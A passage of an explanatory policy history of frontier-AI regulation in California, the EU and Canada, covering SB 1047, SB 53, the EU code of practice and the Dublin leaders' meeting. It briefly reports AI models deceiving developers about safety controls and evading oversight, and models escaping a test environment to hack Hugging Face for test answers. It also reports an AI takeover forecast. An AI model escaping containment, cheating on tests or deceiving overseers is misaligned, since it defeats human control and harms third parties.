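Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state Senate, he objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

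Newsom's complaint that the bill overlooked small models resembles Li's attack on the threshold, and his complaint that it ignored whether models were put to risky uses is close to Ng's. The two complaints would change the law in different ways, since covering small models would bring in more developers, while limiting the law to risky uses would exempt many of the largest models. Newsom did not mention open models, the shutdown duty or liability for other people's misuse, although open development was central to Li's and LeCun's case.

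He also agreed with Wiener and other supporters that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he wanted any law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. He cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as an example of the right approach.

The scientists who opposed the bill probably did not cause the veto. Around the time of Wiener's town hall on 30 May, Newsom had signalled that he would veto any proposal that overregulated AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Li did not publish her article until August. By then Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI soon joined them, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks. Eight members of Congress also asked for a veto. Fortune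 (2024) reports that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, joined the opposition and, with her colleagues, sided with Li.

Li probably made opposition to the bill respectable. A Democratic governor could cite science, rather than the wishes of technology companies, when rejecting a bill that nearly 80 per cent of voters supported in a national YouGov poll. Hinton and Bengio similarly lent respectability to support for the bill, which may be why Newsom was so careful to say he shared their concern.

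### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics to advise the state on guardrails for frontier models. The other two were Jennifer Chayes, who heads the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who is president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their *Update from the Co-Leads* (2024), for the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, promised a draft in early 2025, a round of public comment and a final report by the summer.

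The governor vetoed SB 1047 and then appointed one of its opponents to study the subject, which could raise the suspicion that he wanted a particular answer. The wider group was more balanced. The lead writers were Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie. The five senior advisers included Percy Liang, a machine-learning researcher at Stanford, and Dawn Song, a computer security specialist at Berkeley. Thirteen more people helped write and edit. The draft's 24 outside reviewers included Arvind Narayanan, Bengio and Lessig, the last two of whom had signed the letter supporting SB 1047.

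The group published its draft on 18 March 2025. An industry association praised it for carefully surveying existing law. Jonathan Mehta Stein, of an advocacy group that had sponsored bills on AI and elections, complained that its main advice to California was to "wait and see", according to CalMatters. Wiener, who had already introduced SB 53, said his office was considering which of the draft's recommendations to add to the bill.

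More than 60 people and organisations sent comments, with academia, business and civil society each supplying at least a quarter. Some objected to the draft's comparison of AI companies with tobacco and oil companies that had hidden what they knew, because AI developers voluntarily publish safety reports. The authors kept the comparison in the final version of 17 June but wrote that they were not attributing the same motives to AI companies. They also thought the evidence about weapons and loss of control had grown since March, and they added the new evidence to the report.

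The final report's position on dangers that nobody has yet observed was surprisingly close to that of the professors' letter. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that evidence includes not only recorded harm but also modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage, and noted that oil companies had used their own models to forecast global warming well decades ago. They were unsure whether the people most worried about AI were right, but thought the stakes of inaction would be "extremely high" if they were.

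The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists understood how a bomb would work before they built one, whereas Britain's chief scientific adviser told peers in 2023 that nobody had such a description of an AI catastrophe. But Bommasani and colleagues used the argument only to justify collecting more evidence. They also advised policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. Li had objected that SB 1047 neglected present harms, and she now put her name to a report that defended acting before harm occurs. The report took no position on any bill, so it does not show that she had changed her mind about SB 1047.

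### From the report to SB 53

The report's main recommendation was transparency. Bommasani and colleagues cited an index in which major developers scored an average of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks. They wanted companies to publish more about their data sources, safety practices, security and pre-release testing, and about the effects of their models in use.

SB 53 covers three of the five. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it identifies and addresses catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and would respond to an incident. It must follow the framework, review it every year and explain any important change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but must keep the full text for five years.

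Each developer writes its own framework, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the bill sets no standard for the disclosures. A developer with low standards can comply by publishing those standards and following them. Because breaking a published promise can lead to a fine, a developer may even be tempted to promise less.

| What the report advised | What SB 53 requires | Outcome |
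|---|---|---|
| Publish more about data, safety, security, testing and effects in use | A published framework and a report on each new model, with no new duties on data or effects | Mostly adopted |
| Independent evaluation, with legal protection for outside researchers | A description of any outside evaluation | Mostly left out |
| Consider protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Protection for employees who work on the most serious risks | Adopted, then narrowed |
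| Compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users | Both, under a narrow definition of an incident | Adopted |
| Avoid thresholds based on company size or on computing alone | A computing threshold, with a revenue test for the main duties | Mostly left out |

Legislators weakened SB 53 most on independent evaluation. Bommasani and colleagues thought such evaluation essential because developers could not fully understand the risks alone, and outsiders have no commercial ties. They also wanted a "safe harbour" for outside researchers, who can lose access to a model or face legal action for testing it without permission. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final vote, along with whistleblower protection for contractors, so an outside tester who finds something alarming has less protection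 than an employee.

Employees are protected if they report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law, much as the report had suggested. But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovers a problem would have to rely on older laws, which mostly protect people who report illegal conduct.

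Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public may also report incidents. The report had recommended combining developer and public reporting, and had advised starting with a narrow set of harms so that important reports would not be lost among trivial ones.

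In the report, Bommasani and colleagues warned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. But SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models pass 10^26 operations. Business groups quoted the report's warning in opposing the bill. Newsom signed it anyway, a year after rejecting SB 1047 for covering only the largest models. He was evidently less concerned about size thresholds than about the burden SB 1047 attached to them.

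### How much the report explains

The Assembly committee wrote that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". It set passages from the report beside the clauses they supported and acknowledged where late amendments had moved away from the report. The Office of the Governor of California also described the law as building on the report in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), and Li, Chayes and Cuéllar welcomed the law in a joint statement. The committee's account is more persuasive because Newsom had commissioned the report and naturally wanted to show that he had used it.

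The timing also suggests that the report influenced SB 53. Wiener's first version of the bill, early in 2025, dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute. In July, after the final report came out, he added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents.

But SB 1047 had already included published safety records, outside audits, whistleblower protection and incident reports, so their appearance in both the report and SB 53 is weak evidence that the report influenced the bill. Two other provisions of SB 53 are stronger evidence. The first requires large developers to regularly send the state a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The committee justified this with the report's warning that models may learn to evade oversight before release. The second requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them about its safety controls.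 *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, calls this a world first. The report had described experiments on such deception but had not proposed that rule.

Companies had more influence on enforcement. The committee states that legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company large enough to face the main duties. Anthropic supported the narrowed bill and wrote that it would formalise what Anthropic and many other developers already did. The company reasonably argued that a legal duty stops competitors from cutting back, but its support also suggests that the law required little of it.

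Newsom's preferences explain much of the rest. SB 53 has no Board of Frontier Models, no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing a dangerous model and no new liability for harm. Newsom had vetoed a bill with those features, and Wiener needed his signature. The report probably helped the two men agree on transparency as an approach both could defend, and it gave legislators a neutral authority to cite. The state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0.

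Li therefore had more influence on the second bill than on the veto, though she shared that influence with two other leaders and some twenty colleagues. Supporters of SB 1047 got its disclosure rules but not most of its powers. Russell urged Newsom to sign SB 53. Russell, Hinton and Bengio also backed SB 813, a separate California bill that Hinton, Bengio and colleagues called the "most responsive, well-designed model yet". Of these two bills, only SB 53 reached the governor in 2025.

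### The law in 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and outsiders can now read the companies' frameworks. They cannot yet see how well the incident reporting works, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to send the legislature its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027. The Department of Technology must give its first advice on updating the thresholds by the same date.

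The best-known incidents of 2026 may not appear in that summary. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that breaks out of a test environment and hacks another company's system would usually fall outside that definition, unless it also deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues had advised officials to start with a narrow definition and revise it as they learned more, and this year's incidents are a good reason to revise it.

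New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. Its legislature passed the bill before California passed SB 53. That version gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. That month Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and Congress has not passed a law to replace California's. If Congress does, SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with the federal rules instead, provided they are at least as strict.

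## The European Union's code of practice and the Dublin leaders' meeting

The European Union has a general law that covers frontier AI, which the US Congress never passed. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and left much of the detail about the most capable models to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts, including Bengio, spent about nine months writing the code. Hinton advised the EU on a single morning, 13 November 2026, when he spoke to its 27 heads of state and government in Dublin. Scientists who thought the danger was exaggerated were also heard, mostly in France.

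### France and the rules for general-purpose models

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put legal duties on the developers of foundation models. In a joint paper that Reuters reported that November, France, Germany and Italy objected that the risk lay in the uses of AI rather than in the technology itself. They wanted developers to regulate themselves through compulsory codes of conduct, at first without penalties.

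LeCun had long argued that governments should regulate uses of AI. In September 2023 the French prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, appointed him to a commission on AI led by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive. Its other members included Arthur Mensch, who had left Google DeepMind to co-found Mistral AI, a Paris company that builds large models, and Cédric O, a former digital minister who was advising Mistral and held shares in it.

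No minister is known to have said that LeCun persuaded the French government to take its position. His argument was also too common to trace to him, since Andrew Ng was making it in Washington and many companies were making it in Brussels. Mistral is a likelier influence. Press reports at the time described intense lobbying by the company, with O as its best-connected advocate. After the deal on the Act, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. His complaint was about French industry and did not depend on any view about whether AI could escape human control.

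The commission delivered its report in March 2024, three months after negotiators had settled the main terms of the Act, so the report cannot explain France's stance either. The commission warned against excessive pessimism and optimism. Most of its 25 recommendations concerned training, computing power, data and investment, at a cost of about €27 billion over five years. It also proposed a world AI organisation, which is more international oversight than LeCun's public remarks would suggest.

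The three governments got part of what they wanted. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, but it backs that code with legal duties and fines.

### Thirteen drafters

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations qualifies. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order and in California's bills. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and hacking.

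The Act sets out these duties in only a few lines, and a company could not tell from them how much testing is enough or when a risk is too great to accept. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that formal technical standards will eventually answer such questions and that the code fills the gap until they exist. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses has to convince the Commission in some other way.

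The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, picked the chairs from independent experts who had volunteered. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) lists four working groups.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
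| 2. Identifying and assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3. Technical measures against systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Governance of systemic risk | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

Governments on two continents were taking advice from much the same small group of people. Rajkumar was the young researcher Ian Hogarth had praised in London a year earlier, and Bommasani was about to become a lead writer of California's report.

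The nine experts in the last three groups wrote the chapter on safety and security. In the first draft, Bengio's group was responsible for three measures. A company would decide in advance which protections each level of danger required, write a safety report on every model covered by the rules, and set out the conditions under which it would stop developing, withdraw or delete a model. In 2023 Bengio had asked the US Senate for a regulator that could halt a dangerous project, but under this draft the company would choose its own stopping conditions and specify which decisions needed approval from an outside body such as the AI Office.

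### Comments and company pressure

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Any of them could speak at working group meetings or send written comments within two weeks. The companies that would have to follow the code also had separate workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October, three weeks before the first draft. The chairs did not announce plans to invite civil society groups to extra workshops until the third draft, in March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*.

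Consulting the companies early made sense because they knew most about what was practical, but it also gave them a head start in a very hurried process. The chairs received 354 written comments on the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). They published the second draft three weeks after the comment deadline, and in that time they also had to brief national experts and members of the European Parliament. They admitted that they had mostly added detail and clarifications, and had put off many of the harder decisions.

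The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of AI to automate AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The final text singles out four for particular attention, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Automated research and discrimination no longer have their own categories. The drafters also dropped their planned "key performance indicators", which would have been specific measures of whether a company was keeping each promise.

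Many of these changes favoured the companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that by the third draft the chairs had "considerably diluted" the safeguards and apparently cut back the protection of whistleblowers. It is less clear which comments led to which cuts. Some objections had a scientific basis as well as a commercial one. Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely downloadable models, responded to the third draft in *EU AI Act*, which objected to defining risks outside an established scientific consensus.

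Loss of control stayed on the list despite such objections. This is the clearest success for the researchers who worried about catastrophe, and Bengio probably had a part in it, since he chaired one of the three safety groups. But Samwald was responsible for identifying risks, and the first draft does not record who proposed what.

Dropping automated research as a category now looks like a mistake. In April 2026 the Commission convened more than 100 specialists in an Expert Forum on Frontier AI. Their report, which Agenda Digitale's *Frontier AI in UE, la strada per la sovranità* (2026) summarises, describes leading developers using their best models to build the next ones, often internally and before any public release. Several of the experts saw this as a move towards recursive self-improvement.

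### Outside testing, from first draft to final text

Independent evaluation, which California's legislators mostly left out of SB 53, survived in Europe, though with exceptions.

The first draft committed companies to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", by the AI Office or suitable outsiders. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out that the Act did not provide for such external tests. One of the Act's introductory recitals does mention internal or external testing, as appropriate. The drafters had not yet worked out what "sufficient" meant. They asked readers when outside testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive, and who would be qualified to do it.

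Industry lobbyists replied that requiring outside assessment went beyond the Act, and that there were too few competent assessors and no settled way to judge their work. The first objection is a fair legal argument, because a code that explains a law should not add to it. The second was true in 2025 but partly circular, since few people will start a testing company when nobody has to hire one.

The wording moved back and forth after that. The Ada Lovelace Institute criticized the third draft but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to excuse themselves from outside assessment than in the second. The European technology policy think tank interface wanted the last round of drafting to go further. It proposed outside assessment by default, exempting only companies that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor.

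The final text requires companies to have independent external evaluators test their models, with two exemptions, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company is exempt if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator, which is close to what interface had suggested. It is also exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, partly by comparing the two models' scores on standard tests.

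The second exemption saves a company from paying for the same tests after every small update. It should be difficult to use for models that are clearly more capable than any before them, which most need outside scrutiny. Its weakness is that two models with similar scores can behave quite differently once they have tools and internet access. Even so, the final duty is probably firmer than the one in the first draft, which had no exemptions but called for "sufficient" testing, a term that could have meant almost anything.

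Bengio deserves little credit for this clause. It started in the governance group, which Schaake chaired. Anderljung, one of her vice-chairs, had co-written a 2023 paper calling for outside scrutiny of frontier models. The working groups cooperated closely, so Bengio may well have supported the clause, but with thirteen drafters, individual contributions are hard to separate.

### Signatures and enforcement

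The Commission received the final code on 10 July 2025, about two months late. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that technology companies were by then pressing the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act itself, which it refused to do at that point. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance.

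Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, IBM and Cohere signed the code. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to Commission text reproduced by AI for Less Suffering. Meta, where LeCun was still chief AI scientist, refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Opinions differ on how much the code requires its signatories to change. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the third draft drew largely on what companies already did or had promised. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the final safety chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". These judgments can be reconciled, because several leading companies already wrote safety frameworks and invited some outside testing, but each decided how much to do and could change its mind. The code requires them to complete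 the whole process before each major release, and a regulator can ask to see the results.

The rules applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

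In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month. The companies may have a defence, because the Act has an exemption for research and some lawyers think it covers tests of this kind. One of the two OpenAI models was unreleased. If the lawyers are right, the code's detailed duties would not apply to some of the most alarming AI behaviour so far.

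The Act also gives scientists a formal way to start an inquiry, through a scientific panel of independent experts that can have up to 60 members under the Commission's rules. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model belongs under the stricter rules but is not being held to them. The Commission can then question the developer or evaluate the model, though it does not have to. This gives the panel more power than most advisory boards have, because ignoring an alert would be more embarrassing than ignoring advice usually is. No alert has become public, so the power is untested.

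### How Hinton came to Dublin

The leaders of the 27 member states held their first meeting about AI in November 2026. Before then, they had mostly discussed AI as a matter of simplifying rules. In June 2025, Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in part of the AI Act, and in April 2026, Germany's chancellor sought an exemption for industrial uses.

Several groups pressed António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings as president of the European Council, to hold a separate session on AI. According to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ προετοιμάζει συζήτηση κορυφής για την ασφάλεια και την AI* (2026), dozens of members of the European Parliament wrote to him in late June. The Expert Forum also wanted AI to become a priority at the highest level. On 2 July Costa met Aghion, who had led the French commission with Bouverot, and announced afterwards that he would propose a discussion. Later that month he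 met another group of experts, including Mistral's chief lobbyist. This account does not mention Hinton, who was invited to a meeting that other people had secured. Some of those people cared more about European industry than about losing control of AI.

The invitation set out two discussions for the morning. Costa wanted the leaders to talk with Mensch about competitiveness, investment and dependence on foreign suppliers, according to dnoticias.pt's *Líderes reúnem-se na próxima semana em Dublin para debater Inteligência Artificial* (2026). They were to talk with Hinton about AI's wider effects on society, including children's safety, elections and cybersecurity, and about how Europe could contribute to international cooperation on the safety of advanced AI.

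Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had already taken a position close to Hinton's. In September she called for pacing the development of frontier models because of their disruptive potential, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries.

Von der Leyen had also received the opposite advice. In 2025 more than 200 scientists and scholars signed a letter asking her to retract her statements about human-level AI and superintelligence. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, argued that she was repeating the speculation of American technology executives who had a financial interest in it. Their suspicion of the executives was reasonable, but it did not show that the forecast was wrong. By the following summer the Expert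 Forum, which included about fifty technical researchers, thought that AI might match or surpass people at all cognitive tasks within a decade or sooner. Von der Leyen's September speech shows no sign that the letter influenced her.

### What Hinton told the leaders

For years Hinton had warned that AI might become smarter than people within ten years. In the week of the meeting, he had been listening to lectures in Toronto by Paul Christiano, who thought "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months". Hinton called that "terrifying" and said he would tell the leaders about it on Friday, according to Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026).

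The most dramatic part of the planned briefing was a forecast taken from Christiano, who told the Toronto audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and cited the Hugging Face break-in as evidence. He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, as well as the committee with the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model. He may therefore know things that outsiders do not, but he also has a responsibility for the company whose models he was describing. The break-in is good evidence that models will attack a computer system to finish a task, but much weaker evidence about when a model could overpower a government.

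Some coverage merged the two men's claims. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*, which cites the Telegraph, reported that Hinton had warned the leaders of a takeover within three years, but the quotation supporting that figure is from Christiano's lecture. The meeting was private, and neither Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister, nor von der Leyen mentioned a date afterwards.

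Hinton's main request, by both Martin's and von der Leyen's accounts, was for global governance of AI. According to McCurry, in *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*, Martin said that Hinton was "advocating strongly for global governance and global regulation". Hinton had described himself as a scientist and not a policy expert, much as he had in 2023, but regarded Europe as "the bastion of regulation" for AI. Martin himself concluded that regulators had to be involved from the design stage. Von der Leyen said that Hinton had set out "enormous risks", in particular from "runaway AI", and wanted Europe to start a system of global governance.

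She also mentioned intensive testing and openness before release, as with medicines, a comparison Bengio had made to the US Senate in 2023. This idea is the most concrete in either account, but it is unclear from her wording whether Hinton or one of the leaders raised it in the discussion.

### What the leaders announced

Mensch told the leaders that Europe had the technology and talent to lead in AI and now needed speed, money and close coordination. According to Boursorama's *IA* (2026), his company, Mistral, had refused to join Sam Altman and Dario Amodei's 2026 calls to slow AI development, which it saw as a tactic to protect the American lead. The suspicion is not absurd, but as the company trying to catch up, Mistral also had the most to lose from a slowdown.

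The announcements afterwards had much more to do with Mensch's part of the morning. Von der Leyen estimated that Europe needed at least €500 billion in investment for "tech sovereignty" and said she would bring a financing proposal to the leaders' next meeting, later in November. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission was also mobilising about €30 billion for seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, and that a special envoy for industrial AI would deliver first results within two weeks. Macron asked for faster decisions and large contracts for European companies.

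The leaders committed no money to addressing AI risk and set no deadline for it. Estonia and Finland asked for a joint European system for responding to serious AI incidents, according to Boursorama (2026), but the leaders did not adopt one. InfoCom (2026) reports that Costa said the public would not trust AI without clear oversight, and that Europe could use its experience with the AI Act to help shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Costa's invitation had already put international cooperation on the agenda, so Hinton's advice supported an existing plan.

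The imbalance does not prove that Mensch persuaded the leaders and Hinton failed to. They had come mainly to discuss catching up with the United States and China, nobody expected major decisions from an informal meeting, and they were also preoccupied with an argument over who should represent Europe in peace talks on Ukraine. Investment was also easier to announce than global regulation, which needs the agreement of the United States and China. The Commission already had plans for computing centres, although disputes over the EU's next long-term budget were holding up some of them.

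Hinton briefed people who could start such negotiations, which nobody drafting a code for companies could do. But Bengio's group and the other drafters have had far more effect on what AI companies must do in Europe, because they gave the Commission clauses it can enforce, while Hinton offered a general aim.

The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, at Alden Biesen in Belgium. Before Hinton spoke, Costa had already told them to expect that session, and the Dublin meeting only set the date. The Estonian and Finnish proposal would be an obvious topic. A plan to test models before release, as medicines are tested, would be better evidence that the leaders had listened to Hinton, provided someone who attended the Dublin meeting says the idea was his.

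## Canada, where Bengio and Hinton work

Bengio lives in Montreal and Hinton in Toronto. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) calls them and Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta the "three so-called godfathers of AI", though most people count LeCun as the third. Sutton won a Turing Award for his work on machines that learn from rewards. He is far less worried about AI than Bengio and Hinton, so the label probably has more to do with national pride than with anyone's view of the danger. The government has promised C$150 million to Bengio's laboratory, but it has no law on frontier AI.

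### Advisory posts

By 2023 Bengio was already a member of the federal Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, set up in 2019 to advise the government on building a Canadian AI industry that the public could trust. In March 2025 the government made him chair of a new Safe and Secure Artificial Intelligence Advisory Group, set up to advise on the risks of AI systems and how to reduce them. That July he also joined the advisory board of a British-led fund for alignment research, alongside Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln (Government of Canada, 2025). Canada's AI safety institute contributed C$1 million, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

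Hinton does not appear to have held a comparable federal post since 2023. He helped found the Vector Institute in Toronto, one of three national AI institutes that receive federal money, and became its chief scientific adviser. He has warned Canadians mostly in speeches and interviews, and his best-documented briefing of heads of government took place in Dublin.

Ottawa has funded AI research for much longer than it has tried to regulate AI. Its first national strategy, in 2017, provided C$125 million, mainly for university posts. The 2026 strategy would increase the number of these posts from 143 to nearly 200, according to *Canada’s new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth* (Hemmadi and Osman, 2026). Scientists could therefore seek money for safety research through existing programmes and contacts, but the rules they wanted required Parliament to pass a new law.

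### The failed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. It was part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. The act would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm and biased results. It left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, which officials expected to take about two years to write. In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that listed high-impact uses, such as hiring and health care, and added duties for general-purpose systems.

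Bengio supported the bill. In April 2023 he joined dozens of researchers and business people in urging Parliament to pass it quickly, and in February 2024 he testified before the House of Commons industry committee. He told MPs that AI as capable as people might be two decades or only a few years away, and that society was not ready. He mainly wanted the government to move faster. He said it should immediately make companies register their most powerful systems, without waiting for the full regulations, and that developers should have to show that those systems were safe.

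A register would have cost little and would have let officials see who was building what. But Biden's executive order had imposed a similar reporting duty in the United States three months earlier, so if Canada had adopted a register, it would have been hard to tell whether the idea came from Bengio or from the American order.

Civil liberties groups and unions wanted ministers to withdraw the AI part of the bill and consult the public properly. One of their objections was that the department that promotes the AI industry would also have enforced the rules. Companies complained that the duties were vague. The committee was still working through the privacy clauses on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and prorogued Parliament, which ended the session and all the government's unfinished bills, including this one.

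The prorogation explains why the act died, but not why the government hasn't revived it. The privacy reforms in Bill C-27 and a separate bill on online harms died at the same time, and the government introduced new versions of both in June 2026. But the law firm Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) points out that the government's November 2026 budget proposes no successor to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

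The change of prime minister is a better explanation. Mark Carney, who replaced Trudeau, treated AI as a matter of economic growth and appointed Evan Solomon as the country's first AI minister. Within weeks Solomon said he would put less emphasis on regulation, although Bengio's advice on the danger had not changed. Canada was also trying to avoid a worse trade dispute with the United States, and in June 2025 it dropped a tax on large technology companies under pressure from Trump. A law that applied mostly to American models could have restarted that argument.

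### The safety institute

In April 2024, two months after Bengio gave evidence, Trudeau's government promised C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute, which it opened that November. Academic researchers do part of the institute's work through CIFAR, a research organisation that had supported Hinton and Bengio when neural networks were unfashionable. The National Research Council runs projects that the government chooses.

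Bengio probably helped bring about Canada's AI safety institute, since he had spent the previous year asking governments to fund safety research. But Britain and the United States already had institutes, and Canada opened its own about a week before the first meeting of an international network of them. A government that wanted to take part in that meeting had enough reason to create an institute without his influence.

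Carney's government has since pledged another C$50 million for the institute to track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate models. Hemmadi and Osman report that Solomon asked the institute to examine OpenAI's safety protocols after a teenager killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The teenager had exchanged disturbing messages with ChatGPT, and OpenAI had not told the police about them. Solomon also cited the institute's abilities when he told The Logic, a business news site, that Canadian institutions could withstand Anthropic's Mythos model, which is very good at breaking through cyberdefences. The institute thus has some standing in Ottawa, but it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

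### The task force and the 2026 bills

In September 2025 Solomon appointed a task force to propose ideas for a new national strategy. The government also held a 30-day public consultation, which it called a "sprint", according to The Dais' *Reflections on Canada’s 2025 Federal Budget* (2025). The consultation received more than 11,000 submissions.

The task force eventually had 28 members, mostly from companies, investment firms and universities. Neither Bengio nor Hinton belonged to it, but Sam Ramadori, co-president of Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, did, which gave LawZero a direct way to contribute to the strategy. Joelle Pineau, a machine-learning researcher who had led AI research at Meta and was now chief AI officer of Cohere, was also a member. Within about a year the government had promised money to both LawZero and Cohere. That doesn't prove that either member asked for it, and it would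 have been odd to leave the country's main model developers off a task force on Canadian AI.

Carney presented the strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026. It reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, and that 36 per cent think it is harmful to society while 34 per cent think it is good. Ministers treated this distrust mainly as an obstacle to adoption rather than as a reason for strict rules on the most capable models. They want 60 per cent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 per cent.

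The two bills introduced that month deal with more familiar harms. Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, would make social media and chatbot services assess and reduce the risks of harmful content, label synthetic material and give users a way to report problems. Bill C-36 would strengthen privacy, particularly for children, and require more openness about how automated systems use personal information. Gowling WLG notes that the budget proposes C$176.3 million over five years for a commission to oversee both regimes.

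The chatbot duties in C-34 cover what a chatbot tells its users. They may well save lives, and after Tumbler Ridge ministers would have found it hard to leave chatbots out. Bengio, however, had asked MPs to find out which companies were building the most powerful systems and to make those companies show that the systems were safe. A developer could comply with C-34 while training a far more dangerous model that the public had not yet used.

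### What LawZero is trying to build

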